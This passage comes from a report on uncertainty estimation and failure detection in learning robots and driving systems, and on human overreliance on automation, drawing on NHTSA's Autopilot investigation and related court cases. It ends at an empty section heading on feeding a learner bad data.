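Training reduces a network's errors on the training examples but does not directly limit its outputs on other inputs. Many common networks extend the trends in their data along straight lines. For example, a network might give each road surface a score z and convert it into a probability that the surface is safe, using 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). In the training recordings, brighter surfaces were safer, and the score rose in proportion to brightness, reaching 2, or a probability of 88 per cent, for the brightest road. A flooded road reflecting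 the sun could be five times as bright as that road, which would give it a score of 10 and a probability of 99.995 per cent, higher than for any road in the recordings.

*SUPER-AD* (2025) shows a similar error in a driving planner that was highly confident that areas off the road were drivable and headed for them. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) describes a further problem with reinforcement learning, which is that a standard agent always outputs a decision. An agent trained on one-way roads and then put among oncoming traffic will still choose an action and give no warning.

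### Why value estimates run high

Errors in a value function tend to be too favourable. In Q-learning, a common family of algorithms, the agent adjusts its estimate Q(s, a), the future reward expected after action a in state s, towards the target

y = r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

where r is the reward it has just received and s′ is the next state. The bias comes from taking the largest estimate. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average. But the larger of the two is 12 in three cases out of four, so it averages 11. With ten such actions it averages almost 12, because the algorithm selects whichever action has the most favourable error.

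The inflated number then becomes part of the target for the previous state, so the error spreads backwards. If every update adds one point in this way and γ is 0.99, the overestimate can build up to 99 points.

Planners have the same weakness. In the proof of their regret bound, Lu and colleagues note that a planner can choose a worse plan because it overestimates the value of that plan's final state or underestimates the value of the best plan's final state.

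One remedy is to choose the action with one network and estimate that action's value with another, as Hoel and colleagues do. If the two networks' errors were independent, the average in the example would be exactly 10. In practice, the second network is an older copy of the first, so they share many errors. Hu and colleagues instead use the lowest of several networks' estimates. With two independent networks, this lowers the average for two actions from 11 to 9.75, a slight underestimate. With ten actions, the average is still too high, at about 11.8.

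### When experience corrects the error

An agent that overrates an alley will drive into it, find the steps and lower its estimate. This is an advantage of learning while acting, since an agent that learns only from recordings cannot try the alley. But an underrated alley can stay underrated indefinitely, because the agent has no reason to go there.

The correction works only if the agent survives the mistake and receives a signal that it made one. Waymo's cars received no such signal when they drove through closed freeway lanes without hitting anything. Similarly, if the delivery robot asks a person for help only when its confidence is below 90 per cent, it gets no answers about the crossings where it was confidently wrong. Asking at random times as well, as the algorithm by Plaut and colleagues does, would reveal some of those errors, but many of the questions would be unnecessary.

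An agent's own mistakes can also spoil its training data. A robot that has fallen over, for example, mostly collects data about lying on the ground, which doesn't teach it much about hopping. Lu and colleagues repeatedly tested the policies of two learning agents from a standing start as the Hopper robot's hidden target speed changed. TD3's policy, which collected its own data, learned faster at first but got worse over time. The policy inside Adaptive Online Planning, which learned from the planner's data, did not get worse. Both used the same optimisation procedure, so Lu and colleagues think the difference probably came from exploration. When they later retrained both policies on the first target speed, the one from Adaptive Online Planning learned faster than a new network, while TD3's did about as well as a new one.

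### Disagreement between networks

The most common detector of epistemic uncertainty is an *ensemble*, a set of networks that engineers train separately from different random starting parameters. Where there is plenty of training data, the networks are pushed towards the same answer. Elsewhere their answers may differ, and the spread is a warning. The method assumes that the networks will differ wherever training data is scarce.

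Hoel and colleagues trained ten networks to drive a simulated truck on a one-way motorway. To encourage differences between the networks, they trained each on a different random half of the experience and added a fixed random function to its output. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the ten value estimates divided by their mean. Disagreement settled at about 0.01 in familiar traffic, so they set the limit at 0.02. It exceeded 0.2 when the truck faced oncoming vehicles.

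In one test, a car had stopped in the truck's lane, which never happened in training. A truck controlled by a single network braked too late and hit it. Following the ensemble's average estimate, which favoured keeping the same speed, would also have caused a collision. But disagreement within the ensemble exceeded the limit as soon as the car came within sensor range, 200 metres ahead, and the truck braked hard. It needed about 78 metres to stop from 25 metres per second. Disagreement exceeded the limit by much less when a speeding car approached from behind. It was just above 0.025 for changing lanes, so a limit of 0.03 would have allowed the lane change.

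An earlier study had more mixed results. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents on a limited number of small grids, each with a goal and one square of lava, and then tested them on new grids without further learning. A standard agent sometimes entered the lava even after training on 1,000 grids. Averaging nine networks reduced these catastrophes significantly, as did adding a *blocker*, a separate network that blocked actions it classified as catastrophic. With more than 100 training grids, however, the blocker also made the agent reach the goal less often.

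Kenton and colleagues then tested agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. Ensembles of five agents fell into the lava about as often as a single agent. They suspect that the delay between action and harm explains the difference from the grid results. On the grid, a bad move leads straight into the lava, while in CoinRun the agent lands in it several steps after jumping.

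The ensemble still helped predict the falls. Kenton and colleagues combined the mean and spread of the five value estimates into a warning score and tested it on 1,000 new levels. For agents trained on ten levels, including the spread improved predictions of a fall one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead or for agents trained on more levels. They propose using such warnings to call for human help, but a warning one step before the fall comes too late, because an agent in mid-air can no longer avoid the lava.

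### Ensemble disagreement in Adaptive Online Planning

In Adaptive Online Planning, a change in the world raises the error in the value estimates but not the disagreement among the six networks that produce them. Each estimate depends only on the network's parameters and the observed state. When Hopper's target speed changes without appearing in the observations, neither changes at that moment, so each network's estimate for a given state stays the same. If the six estimates for a state are 49, 50, 50, 50, 50 and 51, and the change lowers the true value to 10, their standard deviation is still about 0.6, far below the algorithm's threshold of 8. The squared error of their average is 1,600, far above the threshold of 25.

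All six networks learned from the same past data and were accurate on it. The members of an ensemble can therefore agree and still be wrong when they share an outdated assumption or lack the same input. Disagreement may rise once the robot reaches unfamiliar states or starts training on new rewards, but the robot may have fallen over by then.

Lu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both signals are suitable measures of the agent's uncertainty, though in their text they describe a jump after each change only for the error. When they varied the disagreement threshold from 4 to 14 in this environment, the average reward stayed between 0.42 and 0.47, well within the variation between runs. This is consistent with disagreement contributing little here, but doesn't prove it.

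The agent's perfect model let it simulate the new rewards and compare them with its old estimates before moving, which is why the error signal worked so quickly. A real robot would have to act first and then compare the outcome with its prediction.

Using prediction error in this way assumes that the robot can be surprised at least once without serious harm, and that the world is fairly predictable, because randomness produces errors too. A robot that predicts which way pedestrians will turn at the fork will be wrong half the time however much it learns, so a simple alarm based on prediction error would keep going off there.

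### The uncertainty signals in SAGE

SAGE, the driving system that Hu and colleagues published in 2026, also uses an ensemble, but it measures something else. Each network predicts what will happen next as a mean and a spread. SAGE averages the spreads and treats the result as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. But the networks learn those spreads by fitting the variation in their data, so the spreads mainly describe randomness. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between the means. The two add up to the total:

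total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of their means

Suppose three networks predict the gap to a pedestrian at the fork. They have seen many such pedestrians, and all predict 10 metres with a spread of 2. For an unfamiliar vehicle, they predict 4, 10 and 16 metres, each with a spread of 0.5. SAGE's measure falls from 2 to 0.5, although the networks' disagreement, measured by the standard deviation of their means, rises from 0 to 4.9. Predicted spreads may also grow in unfamiliar conditions, but the training doesn't ensure this.

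Hu and colleagues combine the average spread, as a measure of uncertainty, with the predicted chance of a safety violation into a signal they call fear. Fear rose when they moved the simulated car to a new route, which they interpret as the system identifying the route as unfamiliar and potentially hazardous. But they report only the combined signal, so fear could have risen because the predicted chance of a collision was higher, even if uncertainty did not increase.

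SAGE's novelty signal, called curiosity, is the distance between the predicted next state and the actual one, so it is available only after the car has acted. SAGE uses a moving average of recent curiosity to decide how much fear to tolerate before an expert takes over. This could work well in rain that gets gradually heavier. It is less useful when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck, because the surprise doesn't enter the average until the next step. In the researchers' test of that situation, the steps were half a second apart, and a car at 40 mph travels about 9 metres in that time. Before the average updates, any protection has to come from the fear signal, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge may be miscalibrated in highly unusual situations or when sensors fail.

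### Distance from the training data

A detector can also check whether the policy's inputs resemble the training data, without looking at its outputs. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compares this approach with two kinds of ensemble. The agent chose the picture quality for streaming video and switched to a simple fixed rule when a detector raised the alarm. Video streaming isn't safety-critical, but it allowed a fair comparison. The researchers set all three detectors to give the same performance in familiar network conditions, then tested them on 30 combinations in which the training and test conditions differed.

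The distance detector, which drew a boundary around most of the training data, had the best average and the best worst case. An ensemble of value functions had the best single result. An ensemble of policies did worst, averaging below a random choice of picture quality. Rotman and colleagues suggest that separately trained agents can learn different but equally good policies, which then disagree even in familiar conditions. This disagreement forces engineers to set the alarm threshold too high. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that modern robot policies can also complicate failure detection, by switching between quite different actions from one moment to the next.

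Distance detectors treat unfamiliar inputs as dangerous and familiar ones as safe, so a pedestrian in an unusual costume may trigger a false alarm. They also need a measure of distance that reflects the differences that matter. Local generalisation has the same problem with a school bus's stop arm, which changes little of the image when it extends but means that drivers must stop.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

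All these detectors need a threshold. *Conformal prediction* uses past runs to set one that limits the rate of false alarms. Suppose engineers record 20 successful runs and note the highest warning score in each. To allow false alarms on at most 10 per cent of successful runs, they take 90 per cent of 21 (one more than the number of runs), round up to 19, and use the 19th-lowest score as the threshold. A new successful run is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 2 in 21 chance, or 9.5 per cent, of exceeding the threshold. With only 20 runs, the lowest rate they can guarantee is 1 in 21. To guarantee a rate of at most 1 per cent, they need at least 99 successful runs.

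A threshold set from successful runs guarantees a limit on false alarms, regardless of the quality of the warning score. It doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. If the score is useless, the detector will miss most failures while still meeting the guarantee.

It also assumes that old and new runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A change in the weather, the streets or the policy breaks this assumption. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) also leaves out the small-sample correction, and for that reason describes its own error level as only approximate. In the example, leaving it out would mean using the 18th score instead of the 19th, which would raise the false-alarm rate to 14 per cent.

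### Recent measurements

Zollo and Zemel tested four kinds of robot model that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They ran 500 simulated trials for each of 22 combinations of model and task set. They measured confidence as the average probability that the model gave to the parts of the movement it selected.

The robot's confidence score for its next movement was informative, but its reliability varied. Averaging the score over 20 rewordings of the same instruction reduced the expected calibration error by up to about 40 per cent. The error differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions of movement, such as rotating the wrist and closing the gripper. In the runs tracked over time, calibration improved until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. One reason is that the score covers only the next movement, so a robot that has knocked over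 a bottle it can't set upright can still have high confidence in what it does next.

The trials took place in simulation, mostly in conditions similar to those in training. The main analysis sorted each set of 500 trials into 12 groups of about 42. Even a group with no failures is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 7 per cent, by the rule of three.

Other studies measured how well detectors catch failures during a run. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) tested an estimate of epistemic uncertainty on nine simulated tasks that the robot completed between 30 and 70 per cent of the time. With a conformal threshold set from 20 runs per task, the detector classified 79.4 per cent of runs correctly. Its average detection time was 47 per cent of the maximum run length, which may be too late to prevent harm earlier in the run.

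Results were worse on a real robot arm in changed conditions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested failure detectors that read a robot model's internal activity, using clutter, new objects, different lighting and new tasks. For one robot model, an existing detector called SAFE had an F1 score of 0.41. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. Adding deliberately altered scenes and instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data raised its score to 0.54, which is still below the 0.73 it would have scored by always predicting failure.

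That comparison needs some care because F1 does not count successful runs that a detector correctly leaves alone, and a score of 0.73 for always predicting failure implies that about 58 per cent of the runs failed. The detectors' scores are also averages over nine thresholds, some of them probably poor choices. A detector that always sounds the alarm is useless in practice, but an average of 0.54 is still too low to rely on near people. With a second robot model, the improved detector scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

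Two driving studies compared predicted probabilities with what happened. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) reports calibration errors below 10 per cent for predictions of whether another car will change lanes, even before any correction, and below 6 per cent for its best model. Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, tested a system that predicts collisions for a simulated car. Where it predicted a 35 per cent risk, collisions occurred in 24 per cent of cases, so it overestimated the risk. Its forecasts of other road users' positions were less accurate further into the future. The error of the best forecast averaged 0.5 metres over the first two seconds but reached 2 metres at four seconds, more than half the width of a lane.

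Better calibration can make driving and navigation safer, within limits. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that a robot planning its way around pedestrians succeeded more often when its forecasts were well calibrated, but modest improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference. *ELLIPSE* (2026) corrected a poorly trained predictor by calibrating it on more varied data. The regions meant to contain the right position 90 per cent of the time became much more reliable but also much larger. A robot that must allow for very large regions may find no acceptable path.

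Rajaprakash and colleagues kept the robot's policy frozen while they trained, calibrated and tested their detectors. If the robot keeps learning, each update can change the internal activity the detectors read, and the old threshold loses its guarantee. Wang and colleagues' fleet has eight tasks, so recalibrating with 20 runs per task would take 160 runs for every new version, and the fleet would probably be running a later version before those runs finished.

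## When people trust the system too much, and what counts as misuse

Most people who rely on a machine never see its confidence score. They judge what it can do from how it has behaved so far, what its makers call it and what other people say about it. If they overestimate it, they may stop watching when they should be ready to step in, or give it work it can't do safely.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

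The usual vocabulary comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. *Use* means voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* means relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* means neglecting automation or using it too little. *Abuse* means that designers automate a function, or managers introduce automation, without due regard for the effect on human performance.

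Suppose a remote supervisor watches ten delivery robots on screens and can stop any of them. Turning away from the screens because the robots usually cope is misuse. Stopping the robots at every kerb, including the ones they handle well, is disuse. If the company assigns sixty robots to each supervisor without checking whether anyone can follow that many, that is abuse. The supervisor may then misuse the robots because there are too many to watch.

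Parasuraman and Riley blame disuse mainly on false alarms. Designers often underestimate how many there will be because they forget how rare the danger is. If one crossing in 1,000 is dangerous, a detector that catches 99 per cent of dangerous crossings and raises a false alarm at 1 per cent of safe ones will produce about ten false alarms for every real one, and a supervisor may soon start to ignore them all. If danger were equally rare, a conformal threshold that allows false alarms on 10 per cent of successful runs would produce about a hundred for every real one.

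Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues note in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a report for the US Army, that earlier research had often found operators relying on automation too much and had also often found them neglecting it. A remedy for one mistake can easily cause the other. For example, a supervisor who has heard many warnings about overreliance may stop robots that were working well.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define misuse slightly differently, as the failures that occur when people unknowingly violate a system's critical assumptions and rely on it inappropriately. Suppose a driver reads email for ten miles while a driver-assistance system steers, and arrives safely. This is misuse under Parasuraman and Riley's definition, but it may not be under Lee and See's, because nothing failed. The older definition is more useful for safety because investigators can use it to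 count the behaviour before it hurts anyone.

### Trust that matches ability

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, and a person can have one without the other. A supervisor with sixty robots may distrust all of them and still rely on them, because there is no time to check them. Low trust in a survey is therefore weak evidence that people are monitoring the system.

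Trust is well calibrated, in Lee and See's sense, if it matches what the system can do. (This is separate from the calibration of a model's own confidence score.) *Overtrust* exceeds the system's ability, and *distrust* falls short of it. Trust should also have good *resolution*, which means it changes as much as ability does. A supervisor's trust has poor resolution if they expect a delivery robot to do as well on wet crossings as on dry ones even though rain makes the robot much less reliable.

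Finally, trust can be more or less specific. With high *functional specificity*, a supervisor might trust a robot's braking but not its choice of route. With high *temporal specificity*, trust follows changes in ability from one moment to the next. Temporal specificity is hard with a learning agent, because a supervisor can see that it has started to rain but can't see that an update an hour ago changed how the robot handles kerbs.

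According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a system on how well it has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Learning makes the first two less reliable, because some of the robot's past performance came from policies it no longer uses, and an explanation of how it chose its actions last month may be out of date. Its purpose stays the same, but knowing that a robot is meant to deliver parcels safely doesn't help predict whether it will stop at the next crossing.

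### Four meanings of misuse

Lu and colleagues warned of misuse without defining it. The word has at least four meanings in discussions of automation, and each kind of misuse needs a different remedy.

In human factors, misuse means *overreliance*: a user trusts the system where its performance doesn't warrant it. This report uses that meaning unless stated otherwise. Better training, displays and attention checks may help reduce overreliance.

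*Unsuitable deployment* is an organisation's decision to use a system for work it can't do acceptably. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) gives a Dutch example. In 2013 the tax authorities introduced a self-learning algorithm to detect errors and fraud in childcare benefit claims. It used nationality as a risk factor and gave non-Dutch applicants higher risk scores. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and made them repay large sums. Some officials may have relied too heavily on individual scores, but training them to be more sceptical would not have corrected the decision to use such a system. The case resembles what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse, except that their definition concerns effects on the people who operate the automation, and the victims here were outsiders.

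*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is a term from product-safety law and standards. The EU's AI Act defines it as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The term is mainly about the maker, who has to anticipate such use and design for it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) similarly requires driver-assistance systems to aim to prevent reasonably foreseeable risks of misuse or abuse by the driver. This "abuse" is by the driver, whereas Parasuraman and Riley use the word for something designers and managers do.

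Foreseeable misuse often consists of overreliance, but the two can occur separately. For example, any maker of delivery robots should expect children to climb onto them for a ride, but a child who does this isn't relying on the robot's judgement.

*Deliberate harm* means using a system to hurt others or corrupting it so that it causes harm. For example, an attacker might feed false data to a robot that learns from its surroundings. Warnings to users won't stop this, so the remedies come from security.

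### Some hard cases

Suppose a carmaker advertises that its car drives itself, but the manual tells the driver to watch the road at all times. If a driver believes the advertisement and looks at a phone, this is overreliance, because the driver trusts the car to do more than it can. The term doesn't imply any particular degree of blame. It is also foreseeable misuse if the maker could have expected buyers to believe the advertisement. UNECE's regulation advises against marketing terms that national authorities have judged misleading.

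There is also an argument that the driver didn't misuse the car in the legal sense at all. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the maker's promotional material as well as its instructions. If the advertisement presents unsupervised driving as the purpose, a driver who doesn't supervise is using the product as sold, and the fault lies in the product or the advertisement. (The Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation, but its definition is a useful way to think about the case.)

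Another driver hangs a weight on the steering wheel to defeat a sensor that checks for hands. This driver evidently knows that the car requires supervision, so misleading marketing is a poor excuse. The act is deliberate, but it belongs with overreliance because the driver doesn't intend to harm anyone. It becomes foreseeable once the maker knows that people use such weights.

Whether behaviour counts as misuse depends on what the system requires people to do. A passenger who sleeps in the back of a driverless taxi isn't misusing it, because passengers aren't required to do anything, but sleeping behind the wheel of a car with driver assistance would be extreme overreliance. An operator can change what people are required to do by moving the system to a new role.

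In a final example, teenagers repeatedly jump in front of a delivery robot that is still learning, then leap aside at the last moment. They only want to annoy it, but the robot may learn that people always get out of the way. The data could look exactly like data from a deliberate attack, so a defence that protects the robot's learning can't depend on working out what people intended.

### From good performance to an uncaught failure

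The argument that overconfidence leads to harm has four steps:

1. Good routine performance raises trust.
2. Higher trust lowers monitoring.
3. With less monitoring, a rare failure goes uncaught.
4. Learning makes this worse, because the system's behaviour changes after users have formed their expectations.

The first step has good support. In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*, Lee and Moray (1992) asked volunteers to run a simulated pasteurisation plant. The volunteers' trust in the plant's controls fell after a fault and recovered only gradually. But Lee and See note that trust changes substantially with the automation's ability in some people and barely at all in others. Trust can also rise without personal experience of good performance, for example through a system's reputation.

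In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a computer simulation with three flight tasks. The volunteers tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about four in five when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers monitored the gauges well when that was their only task, so constant reliability reduced monitoring mainly when people had other tasks to do.

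People who are prone to complacency about automation can be better at noticing its failures. Lee and See describe a study that measured this tendency with a questionnaire. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with a high tendency detected 53.4 per cent of failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for people with a low tendency. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. Whatever the explanation, a company can't solve the problem of overtrust by hiring sceptics. Expertise doesn't necessarily protect people either, since another study Lee and See cite found that pilots relied on automation more than students did.

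The second step therefore needs rewording. Steady performance and competing tasks can lower monitoring, even in people who aren't especially trusting.

The third step is true only if an attentive person could have caught the failure. If a system gives half a second's warning, monitoring makes little difference. Lee and See mention an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and didn't take over as it flew them into a crash. They also describe the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship whose crew had many hours to notice a navigation fault but failed to do so until the ship ran aground. How quickly an inattentive person can take control is a separate question.

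### When an update surprises its users

The most direct evidence for the fourth step comes from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019). *Updates in Human-AI Teams* studies people who see an AI system's recommendation and then decide whether to follow it. These people gradually learn where the system goes wrong, but an update can make the system more accurate overall while moving its errors to places where nobody expects them.

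Suppose a system advises a supervisor on 1,000 crossings and gets 800 right. All 200 errors involve parked vans, so the supervisor has learned to check those crossings and always judges them correctly. Together they make no mistakes. After an update, the system gets 900 right, and its 100 errors all involve cyclists. The supervisor still checks the vans and accepts the advice everywhere else, so she misses all 100 errors. The update has raised the system's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent but lowered the pair's from 100 to 90 per cent.

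Bansal and colleagues measure this with a *compatibility score*:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In the example, the old version got 800 crossings right and the new one still gets 700 of those right, so the score is 87.5 per cent. An update that fixed half the van errors and introduced no new errors would have the same overall accuracy and a score of 100 per cent.

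In one experiment, crowd workers judged simulated products with advice from a system that was updated partway through. When the update made the system more accurate but introduced unfamiliar errors, the workers and the system together performed worse. They performed better after a compatible update, meaning one that didn't introduce such errors. Bansal and colleagues then found that ordinary training methods didn't produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks.

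Their remedy is to change what the training minimises:

usual error + λ × error on the cases the old version got right

The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes new mistakes. At zero, compatibility has no effect on training. Higher values preserve more of what users have learned but may reduce accuracy. Bansal and colleagues found that they could often make updates more compatible while keeping them accurate.

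The experiment supports the claim that an update can make a team perform worse, but it doesn't establish that updates usually do. Its participants made repeated judgements with frequent feedback, which let them learn the system's weak points. A driver may see too few failures to develop an accurate understanding that an update could make outdated. The harm should be largest among experienced users who have learned to work around a system's faults, who are often the people an operator relies on most.

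Continuous learning adds a difficulty that the experiment did not test. After a single large update, the company can at least tell users what has changed. If a robot's parameters change every few minutes, the company may not know what to tell them. Small changes might give people time to adjust, but only if they notice the changes, and a robot may misjudge cyclists for a long time before a collision reveals the problem.

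### When more trust is justified

Trust should rise when a system improves. If a robot used to fail at one crossing in 100 and now fails at one in 10,000, a supervisor who still watches it as closely could spend that time on something more useful. Overtrust means trusting a system more than its ability warrants, so rising trust alone is not evidence of it.

Whether the outcome is safer depends on two quantities:

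uncaught failures per mile = failures per mile × share of failures that people miss

Suppose a driver-assistance system needs correction once every 100 miles and its driver misses 1 per cent of these occasions, so one failure goes uncaught every 10,000 miles. An update then reduces the need for correction to once every 1,000 miles. If the driver relaxes and misses 5 per cent, one failure goes uncaught every 20,000 miles, which is half the original rate. If the driver misses half, one goes uncaught every 2,000 miles, which is five times the original rate. The update reduces uncaught failures as long as the driver misses fewer than one in ten of the occasions that need correction.

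UNECE's regulation assumes that drivers supervise a system less as it improves. It warns that a better system makes drivers more likely to trust it to work correctly every time, "even to the point of confusing the system with fully automated driving". This is plausible, but the regulation gives no figures from which to calculate whether the decline in supervision outweighs the improvement in the system.

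The reply is also less convincing for rare situations. An update may halve the number of jerky lane changes without improving the car's response to a stopped fire engine. Drivers experience the smoother lane changes every day and may conclude that the whole system has improved. In Lee and See's terms, their trust has low functional specificity, meaning that it doesn't distinguish between the system's functions. This trust would be justified if the functions became more reliable together, but drivers have little way to check whether they do.

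Once a system is reliable enough to need no supervision from its user, the user's overreliance stops being a problem. Waymo's safety, for example, doesn't depend on passengers watching the road. The most dangerous stage may be the one before that, when the system works well enough that people stop watching it but still needs their supervision.

### Tesla's Autopilot

The best-documented example of this stage is Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering within a lane. Tesla classes it as Level 2 driver assistance, meaning that the driver must supervise it constantly. NHTSA spent almost three years investigating it and reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which somebody had initially alleged that it was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows:

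| NHTSA's finding | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver unintentionally switched off the steering | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta, a more advanced system, was involved | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
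| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the top three rows. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. According to the agency's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), foreseeable misuse by drivers played an apparent role in at least these 13. NHTSA found that Autopilot gave drivers confidence because it was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, but its checks on their attention were weak. The agency concluded that this mismatch created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

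The timings are the strongest evidence that drivers weren't watching. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it was at least ten. A car at 70 mph travels about 156 metres in five seconds. In a partly different set of 135 incidents, 82 per cent of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. In one crash from March 2023, a Model Y at highway speed seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus in North Carolina.

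These figures come only from crashes, so they leave out the cases where drivers looked up in time. They support the claim that uncaught failures involved inattention, but they can't be used to estimate how common inattention was. Drivers can also miss hazards for reasons other than trust, such as tiredness, which can affect drivers in any car.

The 111 unintentional disengagements involve a different mistake. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, automatic steering switched off while cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA believes some drivers didn't realise they now had to steer. It analysed 55 of these cases in detail, and in 43 the crash came within five seconds. These drivers needed to know which mode the car was in. Even an accurate view of Autopilot's abilities would not have protected them, because they were relying on a function that was no longer active.

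Other manufacturers' systems let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver isn't in control, while rivals use words such as "assist" and "team".

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all its vehicles on American roads, for a software update that strengthened the warnings to drivers. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the update worked. Quartz reported that the agency was concerned about crashes in cars that already had the update, and about the results of its own preliminary tests.

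Tesla accepted in its recall notice that the controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances to prevent misuse, but it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. In Tesla's favour, an earlier NHTSA investigation, closed in 2017, found no trend that pointed to a safety defect and noted that Autopilot needed the driver's continual and full attention. Tesla also publishes figures in which cars using Autopilot crash less often per mile than cars without it.

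That comparison doesn't settle the matter, partly because drivers use Autopilot heavily on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Tesla's figures also count mainly crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. But NHTSA's counts don't establish that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall either, because they give no rate per mile, and the agency acknowledges that gaps in Tesla's data leave the true rate uncertain. Even if a system prevents more crashes than it causes, it could still have a defect that kills people.

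### Autopilot in the courts

The most important verdict concerns a crash in Florida in April 2019. 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site citing the website Electrek, reports that George McGee had Tesla's Autopilot on and was reaching for a phone when the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the fault and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

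The jury's division of fault fits the classification above. McGee overrelied on the car if he expected it to handle the junction, and the maker can share responsibility if it should have foreseen this. Tesla said McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

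A fatal crash in Texas raises a similar question about the accelerator. A Model 3 driver hit a family's home, killing a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot. The authorities charged him with manslaughter (Global News, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home*). The investigators' finding favours Tesla, since the driver gave the command to accelerate. The crash would still be a case of overreliance if he had expected the car to stop anyway, but investigators can't tell that from the pedal's position.

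Two other disputes involving Tesla have left open whether the company was at fault or misled its customers. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that Tesla settled the lawsuit in September 2026, and a settlement doesn't determine who was at fault. In October, an appeals court overturned an order that had let customers in California sue as a group over the company's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so because nobody had proved that all the customers saw the same allegedly false statement on Tesla's website. The decision didn't depend on whether the statement was misleading, but it illustrates how hard it is to trace a person's overreliance to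 a particular advertisement.

Cars using driver assistance continue to crash. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, reported that a Model Y left a motorway in Missouri and that Tesla's own filing, which was partly redacted, listed the car's driver assistance as engaged. This doesn't establish that the system caused the crash or that the driver had stopped paying attention.

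On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. The cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can supervise the driving and take over. NHTSA opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified that the vehicles met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). If the system isn't ready, the mistake is unsuitable deployment by the company, not a passenger's failure to intervene.

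Autopilot is evidence about overreliance on driver assistance, but the cars don't change their own policy as they drive, even after a near miss. Tesla's engineers train the software and send it to the cars in updates. The case therefore bears on the first three steps of the argument and has little bearing on the fourth, although NHTSA found the same pattern of crashes across all of Tesla's models and hardware versions, so newer versions had evidently not removed the problem.

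### Feeding a learner bad data

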